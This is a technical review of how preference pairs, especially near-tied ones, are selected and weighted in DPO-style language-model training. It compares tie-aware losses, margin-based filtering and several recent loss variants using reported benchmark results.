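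The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval questions on which models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback beat their own SFT versions. LossDiff–IRM kept 64% of the pairs.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Filtered by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Highest alignment potential | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| LossDiff–IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 |

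The middle range did best on both models, though its lead over alignment potential on Qwen was very small. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs and kept between 52% and 64% of the pairs, depending on the model. If they tuned the cut-offs on the test benchmarks, these results are somewhat inflated.

The model has already trained on the pairs it ranks, so most of their margins have probably become positive, including those in the middle of the ranking. Near ties would then be closer to the bottom, where LossDiff–IRM discards many of them along with the reversed pairs. This resembles Selective DPO, except that LossDiff–IRM also removes the easiest pairs.

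The implicit margin also becomes a worse substitute for influence as training continues. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the two was 0.67 early in training but 0.06 after five epochs, so a developer who uses this method should compute the margins early.

### Does one ranking suit every model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, because their method selected different pairs for different models, especially models from different families. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who report a stable learning order, and Qi and colleagues, who got similar results with each of three selecting models.

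Both findings can be true, because two models' rankings may broadly agree on which pairs are easy but differ on those near a cut-off. A method with four cut-offs is more sensitive to such differences than one that removes a single tail. Qi and colleagues also compared only the final accuracy of the reward models, which could be similar even if the selected pairs were not. A developer can reasonably borrow a ranking from another model to save money, but should test the cut-off on the model that will be trained on the data.

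### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All of these methods need labels to rank the pairs. A developer still deciding which pairs to send to annotators knows only the absolute value of the implicit margin, because the sign depends on which response the annotator will choose.

In this setting, Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that annotating the pairs with the smallest absolute margins generally produced better models than annotating random pairs or those with the largest margins. They also advised spending more of the labelling budget in the early rounds of training. Because they selected pairs before labelling them, their selection could not favour pairs whose labels contradict the model, whereas a signed ranking does. Their experiment is therefore a better test of near ties than Qi and colleagues' experiment.

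Yang and colleagues' result is also harder to reconcile with Selective DPO. Their model's ranking differed from the annotator's on almost half of the small-margin pairs, so those pairs had slightly negative margins once labelled. A filter that keeps only the lowest-loss half of a dataset would probably remove most of them. But the settings differ in ways that may matter. Yang and colleagues used pairs of the model's own recent responses and compared equal numbers of new labels. Gao and colleagues filtered a fixed dataset of responses from other models, where a low margin can also mean that the style is unfamiliar or that the model cannot do the task.

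The later methods by Shen, Sun and Ton and by Zhao and Jun refine the small-margin rule by also accounting for how the responses differ or how uncertain the margin is.

### Hard prompts and hard pairs

"Difficulty" can refer to the prompt or to the pair. A prompt is hard if the model rarely answers it well. A pair is hard if the model, or a scorer, gives the two responses nearly equal scores. Either kind can occur without the other, as these invented examples show for a scorer with access to the correct answers.

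| Prompt | Pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Clear | A correct and an incorrect solution to a competition problem |
| Hard | Close | Two failed proofs with equally serious mistakes |
| Easy | Clear | A correct answer and a garbled one to a simple question |
| Easy | Close | Two correct answers with slightly different wording |

The GRPO gains in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* came from hard prompts, which can supply clear pairs. Standard GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4, so training concentrates on the rare success. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

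A model's implicit margin mixes the two kinds of difficulty. In the addition problem from Gao and colleagues' examples, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so the true margin is wide, but the model has trouble with the pair because it can't do the sum. Selective DPO may discard such a pair, whereas alignment potential would rank it highly if the external score reflected correctness and the model's own margin was near zero.

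Discarding them may make a model worse at maths. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5% with Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of difficult maths pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. Training on 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. A developer who filters by implicit margin could therefore exempt pairs whose answers can be checked with a calculator or an answer key, since a low margin on those pairs is more likely to reflect a gap in the model's skills than a doubtful label.

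## What pair selection does to the decision boundary

Most experiments so far evaluate a model by the answers it writes, but the argument for near-tied pairs is about how well a model tells two responses apart. Chittepu and colleagues plot accuracy on held-out pairs separately from win rates because these are different skills. Evidence on how near-tied pairs affect a model's ability to tell responses apart is limited. Adding them can make a model much less overconfident about close calls if the loss allows for ties, but there is little sign that it teaches the model which of two close responses is better.

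### Three ways to be sharper

A "sharper" model could be one that orders more near-tied pairs correctly, one that orders more clear pairs correctly, or one that is better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, people should choose that response about 70% of the time.

These can move in opposite directions. The close test pair is the earlier one that set accuracy against clarity, with true weights of (1, 1) and a difference of (2, −1.9). In the clear test pair, the responses are equally accurate but one is clearer by 3, and people prefer it 95% of the time. The table shows the probabilities that three models give to the better response.

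| Learned weights | Close pair (truth: 52%) | Clear pair (truth: 95%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 48% | 95% | Wrong order on the close pair, but good calibration |
| (10, 10) | 73% | almost 100% | Right order on both, but overconfident |
| (1, −0.95) | 98% | 5% | Right order on the close pair, wrong order on the clear one |

Multiplying every weight by ten, like shrinking them all in proportion, leaves the boundary where it was, but it ruins the calibration.

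A developer would get the last model by training only on close pairs in which the more accurate response won. Every update moves the weights in the direction (2, −1.9), so the model learns to penalize clarity. Adding an equal number of close pairs in which the clearer response won would prevent this. Accuracy on different benchmark categories can also move in opposite directions. When Qi and colleagues trained on their lowest-margin pairs, Chat-Hard accuracy mostly rose and Reasoning accuracy fell.

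Accuracy on near ties is hard to measure. If people prefer the better response 55% of the time, even a perfect model will agree with only 55% of individual human labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives half credit for accuracy when the model's margin is zero. On exact ties, a model with a margin of zero on every pair would therefore score 50%, the same as a model that confidently picked a side at random, and only a measure of calibration would distinguish them.

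One benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), does measure the size of the margins. Its Ties category uses questions with several correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 5, 4.9 and 4.8 for three correct answers and 2 for a wrong one would pass both tests, while scores of 5, 3 and 2 against 1 would pass only the first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures reward models' calibration on the same benchmark but leaves out the Ties category, because its method requires exactly one correct answer out of four.

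### Two models of a tie

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "about equal". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced it in the DPO loss with two older models that allow ties. Here *d* is the implicit margin of a pair.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α and declares a tie instead:

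$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, starts from the requirement that the two responses' chances of winning keep the same ratio as in the Bradley–Terry model. It then makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of those two chances, with a parameter ν that controls how common ties are:

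$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{first wins})$$

Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3 (about 1.1) and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Margin *d* | Bradley–Terry: first wins | Rao–Kupper: first wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: first wins | Davidson: tie |
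|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

With ν at 1, the Davidson model gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each at half the margin, with a tie whenever the votes disagree.

Both losses widen the margin for pairs labelled as wins, as ordinary DPO does, and push it towards zero for pairs labelled as ties, whether the margin is positive or negative. The Rao–Kupper loss pushes tied pairs harder. At a margin of 2, its weight on the update is about 0.67, compared with 0.23 for the Davidson loss.

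### Training DPO with near-tied pairs

Chen and colleagues' main experiment selected pairs by external margins, using two rules that were very nearly maximum-margin and small-margin selection. They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed the clear pair. The tied pair was the one with the closest scores among the 496 possible pairs, excluding pairs of identical translations. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They trained models on the clear pairs alone or on both kinds together, but never on the tied pairs alone.

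They then computed implicit margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied held-out pairs. The table shows results for β = 0.1. "Spread" is the standard deviation, and the last column is the spread on tied pairs divided by the average margin on clear ones.

| Training | Clear pairs: average margin | Tied pairs: average margin | Tied pairs: spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
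| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

After training only on clear pairs, which match the best translation against the worst, the model's average margin on tied pairs was close to zero, but only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. The model gave most tied pairs a probability near 0 or 1, even though the two translations were almost equal. At higher values of β, the spread of these margins was 9.4 and 7.9, and a margin of 9 corresponds to a probability of 99.99%.

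Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced the spread, but it reduced the margins on clear pairs by a larger factor. Dividing all of the first model's margins by 3.4 would have brought its average margin on clear pairs to the same 2.4 and left a spread of only 3.9 on the tied pairs. On this measure, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO gave no benefit beyond what rescaling would have provided. The two losses with a tie outcome did separate the two kinds of pair, and the same pattern appears at the higher values of β.

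Chen and colleagues also used the Rao–Kupper probabilities to classify each held-out pair as clear or tied. At their settings, a pair counts as tied if its margin is between about −0.85 and 0.85. The model trained on clear pairs recognised 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the tied ones. The model trained on both kinds of pair with the Rao–Kupper loss recognised fewer of the clear pairs (74.5%) but more of the tied ones (71.7%).

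Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO slightly lowered translation quality. Excluding a run that produced long, repetitive text, the best BLEURT score was 67.1 with clear pairs only and 66.6 with both kinds, compared with 61.6 before DPO. The tie-aware losses got back to 67.1 and stayed closer to the reference model. Their KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from the reference model's, was 12 to 20 at that score, compared with 29 to 32 for DPO on clear pairs. This fits the theory that when people have no preference between two responses, the ideal implicit margin is zero, so the model should keep the reference model's ratio between their probabilities.

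### Ties without an order

None of these results shows that a model learned which of two close translations was better. The tie-aware losses cannot teach this, because they treat both orders of a tied pair alike and place the pair on the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model favoured the higher-scoring translation of a tied pair. An average margin of 0.7 with a spread of 13.2 would be consistent with a model that did so only slightly more than half the time.

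A second experiment tested whether it matters which response in a tied pair is labelled as chosen. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin under an earlier DPO model as tied, then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of these pairs. With β = 0.3, ordinary DPO beat human-written summaries 58.6% of the time with the original labels and 60.9% with the reversed ones. On 256 test summaries, that difference could easily be due to chance. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, which ignore the order of tied pairs, reached 68.0% and 68.8%, so for these pairs, knowing that the responses were close helped more than knowing which one won.

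Later work extended the idea. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that when people sometimes see no difference between responses, fitting a model without ties to their choices gives a biased measure of how strong their preferences are, and it offers a correction. Guo and colleagues built a similar threshold into their DPO variant. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one tie parameter could not describe all pairs of chatbots, so it gives each chatbot its own effect on the chance of a tie. This suggests a single fixed α or ν may also be too simple for responses, since some prompts probably produce far more ties than others. Both Chen and colleagues and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* note that they had no large dataset in which people had marked the ties.

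### Wider true gaps are easier to learn

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains why near-tied pairs are the first that a model gets wrong. If the model's error in estimating a pair's gap is smaller than the true gap, the model orders the pair correctly. An error of 0.3 can reverse a true gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 1. Accuracy therefore depends on the sizes of the true gaps and the errors.

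To test the first factor, they created 16 items and used a random neural network to give every pair of items a similarity score between −1 and 1. They treated these scores as the true rewards, sampled comparisons from the corresponding Bradley–Terry probabilities, trained a new network on those comparisons, and measured how often it reproduced the true order. In a second version, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced values in the same order, which made the smallest gap between scores as wide as possible.

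For instance, if three responses scored 0.50, 0.48 and −0.20, their evenly spaced scores would be 1.00, 0.33 and −0.33. The order is the same, but the first response now beats the second 66% of the time instead of 50.5%.

The network trained on evenly spaced scores was substantially more accurate, though its advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The advantage was largest on the 10% and 30% of pairs whose original scores were closest.

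This result is not evidence for training on wide margins, because it doesn't test pair selection. Both networks saw comparisons from the whole range of responses. They differed in the rewards that generated their labels, as if people had started to care more about small differences. A developer who collects human labels can't change those rewards. One who derives labels from a scorer could spread the scores out first, but the model would then learn the wrong strengths of preference. Spacing the rewards evenly may also have widened many of the larger gaps, so widening the smallest ones may not explain all of the improvement.

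### When the training pairs leave gaps in coverage

Pukdee and colleagues link the second factor, the size of the errors, to what they call connectivity. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of disagreement on the training pairs to disagreement on the test pairs between any two reward functions the model could learn. If it is close to zero, two quite different reward functions fit the training pairs almost equally well. For example, comparing only A with B and C with D does not show whether A is better than C.

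In a further experiment, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true scores fixed but changed which pairs were sampled, making the rejected responses increasingly bad ("easy negatives") or increasingly good ("hard negatives"). Connectivity was about 3.3 with uniform sampling and peaked at 4.0 with slightly worse rejected responses. It fell to 0.03 with the easiest negatives and 0.006 with the hardest, and accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was very low.

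The labels are misleading, though, because the chosen responses have to shift along with the rejected ones to keep the true scores fixed. At both extremes, the two responses in a pair therefore come from the same end of the quality range and tend to have close scores. Neither extreme pairs the best responses with the worst. The experiment is evidence against drawing all close pairs from one part of the range, but it does not cover close pairs spread evenly across it.

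Coverage also mattered in real data. The same researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a Skywork reward model. The margins below come from the simple models.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
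| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave the smallest margins but produced a better model than either safety-related dataset. UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same source.

### Best-of-*N* pairs keep the ranking and lose the scale

*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data*, by the same researchers, applies this theory to pairs in which the chosen response is the best of *N* samples. It considers two common ways to pick the rejected response: at random from the other samples, or as the worst of them. In both cases, the better response wins every comparison, and these deterministic labels again push the learned gaps up without limit unless something else restrains them. Because this happens even when the rejected response is picked at random, the cause is the certainty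 of the labels, not the use of extreme pairs.

Pair selection preserves the ranking of responses better than the scale of their rewards. If the model's rewards have an upper limit, then as *N* grows, the learned gaps approach those of a reference case in which the rejected response comes from a separate set of samples. In that case, the worse response sometimes wins, so the gaps are finite and rank all responses correctly. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses. However, the probabilities no longer indicate how many people would agree, so the model can do well on both measures of ranking and still be badly calibrated.

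With limited data, a larger *N* has opposite effects on the two factors. It widens the learned gaps but concentrates the comparisons on the extremes. Comparisons between two middling responses become rare, because the best and worst of *N* samples both fall in the middle half of the quality range only if all *N* samples do. That happens in 25% of pairs when *N* is 2, 6% when it is 4 and 0.4% when it is 8.

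In simulations with an independently sampled rejected response, *N* = 8 did better than *N* = 2 with few pairs but worse with many, trailing by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072 pairs. Real data did not show this reversal. On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Skywork reward model as the standard, a larger *N* helped when pairs were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. Training on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2, although the 8,192 pairs needed half as many generated responses. The researchers suggest that coverage matters less here because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible responses. Accuracy on the closest pairs could also have fallen without showing in the overall figure.

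The analysis suggests that a developer could also sharpen the boundary between harmful and acceptable answers by generating a larger number of mediocre answers, without selecting close pairs. This should work because the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of sampled responses that fall between them in quality. On the safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On school maths problems, where each test pair contained a correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one, sampling more high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy.

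### The comparison that would settle it

Shen, Sun and Ton's study is one of two that come close to comparing the selection rules directly. It included both the near-tie rule and the maximum-difference rule, but it measured overall ranking and the choice of the best response, not accuracy on close pairs or calibration.

The second is more recent and favours wide gaps. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated responses with 30 language models and compared nine rules for choosing which two to show a judge. A reward model, retrained as labels came in, predicted each response's score and how uncertain that score was. The two rules designed to choose pairs with the largest predicted gaps gave the best results overall, for reward models on RewardBench 2 and for models trained with DPO. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled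 data. But none of the nine rules was designed to choose the pair with the smallest gap. The nearest was probably Double Thompson Sampling, which picks the top response in each of two random draws from the score estimates and so tends to pair two good responses.

A direct test would build three training sets of equal size from one pool of scored responses: the closest non-zero pairs, the widest pairs and random pairs. It would train the same model on each set and report accuracy on held-out near ties, accuracy on clear pairs and calibration separately. With human labels, the near-tie test would need thousands of pairs or many judgements of each pair.

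Another version could take less work by reusing the UltraFeedback experiment on best-of-*N* pairs and treating the Skywork scores as the true scores. It would need a rule that picks the pair with the closest scores, labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities so that calibration has a known target, and results broken down by the size of the true score gap. No published study appears to have run either version.

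## Loss functions that use near-tied pairs differently

A developer who doubts the labels on near-tied pairs can keep the pairs and change the loss so that a slight preference no longer counts as a certain one. Some of these losses use outside scores to measure how close a pair is, and others use the margin of the model being trained. Two losses that use the model's own margin treat close pairs in opposite ways, yet papers report gains from both.

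### Soft targets that match the gap

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing two responses apart however slight the preference, because its loss reaches zero only at an infinite margin. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), replace the certain label with a probability that depends on the external margin:

$$t = \sigma(\gamma\, m_{\text{ext}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}} = -\big[t \log \sigma(d) + (1-t)\log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

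Here *d* is the model's implicit margin, or the reward difference if the developer is training a reward model, and γ converts rating points into units of reward. If γ is 1, the target is 0.57 for a pair with a gap of 0.3 and 0.95 for a pair with a gap of 3.

The loss pushes the two responses in a pair apart with strength *t* − σ(*d*), which is zero when *d* equals γ*m*<sub>ext</sub>. For the pair with a gap of 0.3, the push stops once the model's margin reaches 0.3. Beyond that point, the loss reduces the margin, which is why the table has negative numbers.

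| Model's margin *d* | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, any gap | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Soft target, gap of 0.3 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Soft target, gap of 3 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0 |

An exact tie has a target of 0.5, so the loss pushes the pair's margin towards zero, much as losses that model ties do. With a very large γ, MMPO reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

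MMPO still improved calibration. The expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.198 with DPO to 0.097 with MMPO for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on older human preference datasets.

The next table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10. The external margins come from GPT-4's ratings on UltraFeedback and from Reddit users' net votes on SHP.

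| Model and data | SFT only | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO's gains over DPO were larger on the human votes, where ordinary DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it had been after SFT. On UltraFeedback, the gains may be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues removed only the pairs with no score gap, about 6% of the data by their count, the DPO score fell from 7.40 to 6.93, a drop more than three times MMPO's advantage over DPO. Much of that drop probably reflects variation between runs, because exact ties have no correct order for the model to learn.

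The MMPO experiments also tested the two obvious alternatives. Filtering out pairs with small gaps raised the DPO score on SHP to at most 7.08, slightly below MMPO's 7.23. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, lower than ordinary DPO. Softening all labels equally was therefore not enough, which supports matching the target to each pair's gap.

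The results for reward models were similar but more mixed. When a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma picked the best of 16 or 64 responses, the MMPO version did slightly worse than the ordinary one, but with 256 responses it did better, scoring 5.28 against 5.16. Exaggerated reward gaps may do more harm when a developer searches more responses for a high score.

MMPO needs a score gap for every pair. For datasets without scores, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from the similarity of the two texts, because more similar pairs in UltraFeedback tended to have closer ratings. Pang and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset with a different embedding model, so a developer should check the estimate against some real scores before using it.

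### Smaller target margins for ambiguous pairs

A loss function can subtract a target margin that is larger for pairs with a stronger preference. Llama 2's developers trained their reward models this way, setting the margin from annotators' ratings of how much better one response was.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set the target from the model's own margin instead. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss

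$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\log \sigma(d - \gamma_i)$$

where γ<sub>i</sub> is the target for pair *i*. For each batch, the method looks for targets that make this loss small, plus a penalty when the pairs' shares of the total target become unequal. Lowering a target reduces the loss most for pairs with small or negative margins. Those pairs end up with lower targets, and pairs that the model separates widely end up with higher ones.

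Unlike a soft label, a lower target never stops the loss from pushing the responses apart. Even a target of zero gives the ordinary loss, which keeps pushing. The target changes only the weight on the update, σ(γ<sub>i</sub> − *d*), and sometimes by very little. In the Mistral run, the targets ranged from roughly 0.23 to 0.28, which changes the weight only from 0.557 to 0.570 for a pair with a model margin of zero.

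Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as a form of label smoothing that adapts to each pair, but the comparison is loose. Their derivation assumes that the target changes by much less than the model's margin, which excludes the pairs closest to a tie. Their formula also gives a negative amount of smoothing for a correctly ranked pair with a lowered target.

They applied the method mainly to SimPO, which otherwise uses one fixed target. The table shows win rates in per cent, with SimPO first.

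| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 → 55.4 | 31.5 → 37.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 → 31.2 | 20.7 → 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9 → 72.0 | 55.3 → 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3 → 39.0 | 59.0 → 64.8 |

Every result improved, but three of the four AlpacaEval gains are about 2 points or less, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, γ-PO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 24.5% to 25.9% and its Arena-Hard score from 18.7% to 21.9%.

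These results provide little evidence about pairs with close external scores. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues generated five responses, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In their experiments, an "ambiguous" pair is one that the model being trained has not yet learned to separate, even if the two ArmoRM scores are far apart.

### Weights proportional to the gap

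Chang, Sun and colleagues, in *GapPO*, return to external scores and multiply each pair's influence by its score gap. Applied to DPO, such a weight gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,|s_w - s_l|\,\log \sigma(d)$$

One paper compares a pair of responses scored 4.8 and 1.2 with a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9. The score gaps are 3.6 and 0.3, so under the paper's loss the first pair has 12 times the influence of the second at the same model margin. The paper criticizes existing methods for weighting the two pairs equally, but DPO does so only at the first training step.

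Later in training, the weights can even favour the closer pair. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs, one with a large gap and one with a negligible gap. The model assigns the better option a probability of about 50% in the first pair and 8% in the second. The ordinary weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible gap has more influence on training. The paper deals with search problems, not language models, but the arithmetic is the same.

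A gap weight slows training on a near-tied pair, but the loss still pushes the two responses apart without limit, even for the pair with a gap of 0.3. Only an exact tie has no effect. *APO2CS* (2026), also on search problems, uses a gentler weight of one plus the normalised gap, so near-tied pairs keep roughly their ordinary influence and clear pairs gain some.

On UltraFeedback, Chang and colleagues report that their method had higher pairwise accuracy than SimPO and three other methods, for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' rewards also followed the annotation scores more closely. Some of that agreement is expected because the same kind of scores set the training weights. In a separate test by Chittepu and colleagues, a gap-weighted DPO loss of this form raised accuracy slightly but did not improve the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

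### Larger corrections for pairs the model gets wrong

When a model's ranking of a pair disagrees with the label, either the label or the model may be wrong. γ-PO lowers the target margin for such pairs. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) raise it in *AMaPO* because they think existing losses put too much weight on pairs the model has already learned and too little on those it gets wrong.

Like SimPO, their method measures *d* from length-normalised log-probabilities. With μ for the average margin in the batch and *s* for its standard deviation, the target is

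$$g = \max\!\Big(\frac{\mu - d}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\Big), \qquad \text{target} = \begin{cases}\beta e^{g} & \text{if } g > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } g = 0\end{cases}$$

The loss is −log σ(*d* − target), and model updates treat the target as a constant. The next table shows an example batch with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, using β = 3, which is close to the best value in the paper's tests.

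| Model's margin *d* | Target | Weight with no target | Weight with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The method doubles the weight of a near tie, bringing it almost to full weight. But the largest increase goes to the pair with a margin of 0.9, which the model already ranks correctly. Deng, Feng and Lei describe the rule as giving no extra margin to correctly ranked pairs, but under the formula only pairs at or above the batch average get none. In practice, the extra margin depends more on whether a pair falls below that average than on how badly the model misranks it.

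AMaPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 over SimPO for all four models:

| Model | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.1% | 34.5% |

They also used RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences whose hardest category pairs a better answer in a worse style with a worse answer in a better style. Accuracy in that category rose by about 2 points for three of the models and fell by about 2 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral. It never exceeded 25.4%, so every model still preferred the worse answer in the better style most of the time.

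The evidence for the exact formula is mixed. On the base Llama model, removing any part of it lowered the length-controlled win rate. On the instruction-tuned model, also giving well-learned pairs extra margins raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.2 to 6.7.

The opposite policies had similar effects on the two instruction-tuned models that both groups used. γ-PO gained 1.1 points over SimPO for Llama and 1.9 for Mistral, and AMaPO gained 1.4 and 2.4. The groups used different scorers to build their pairs, and differences this small could be due to chance, so these results are no reason to prefer either policy. Mislabelled pairs should make the difference clearer, because AMaPO trains hardest on pairs that its model ranks opposite to their labels, but Deng, Feng and Lei report no test with flipped labels.

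### Asking which preference is stronger

Every loss that uses an external gap depends on the scorer's scale, and raters use scales inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale by asking only which of two preference pairs has the larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They call the answer a preference over preferences.

Suppose the annotator says that the preference in pair *S* is stronger than the preference in pair *W*. The true reward gap in *S* must then be larger than the one in *W*, so the model's margin on *W* can serve as the target for *S*:

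$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(d_S - \text{clip}_{[0,\,M]}\big(\hat d_W\big)\Big)$$

The loss treats the target as a constant because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. For stability, the method limits the target to between 0 and *M*, which was 10 in the experiments, and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

The loss pushes only the stronger pair in each comparison. The main experiments used UltraFeedback ratings to decide which pair was stronger and left out comparisons whose margins differed by less than one point. Since a rating margin cannot be negative, a pair rated less than a point apart could never be the stronger one. Near-tied pairs therefore served only as a baseline for clearer pairs to exceed, and the model never trained directly on their labels.

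Chittepu and colleagues chose the comparisons in two ways. The balanced method compares each pair with two weaker ones, so pairs appear as the stronger one about equally often. The random method draws two pairs at random, so pairs with clear preferences appear as the stronger one more often. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the model ranks correctly.

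| Loss | Accuracy | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | 11.7% |
| DPO weighted by the rating gap | 72.1% | 77.1 | 11.0% |
| DPO with the rating gap as target margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 12.4% |
| Preference over preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7 | 12.3% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 14.2% |

The balanced method was much more accurate, mostly because it ranked more pairs with small rating gaps correctly. It did worse on pairs with large gaps, and its answers were no better than those from DPO with a rating-based target. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the balanced model overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

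Both methods used 120,000 comparisons, twice the number of preference pairs, with the same training settings as DPO, so the model probably received about twice as many updates. This may explain some of the gain.

In a smaller test on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger. The length-controlled win rate was 12.4% with random comparisons, against 8.9% for DPO and 11.8% for DPO with rating-based targets. Accuracy was 63%, the same as with DPO. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people would find these comparisons easier than giving scores, but did not test this with human annotators.

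### DPO for clear pairs, imitation for the rest

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, by Pang and colleagues, proposes MixDPO, the most direct attempt to use near-tied pairs differently. MixDPO trains the model on clear pairs with DPO, then trains it to imitate the chosen responses of the closest pairs.

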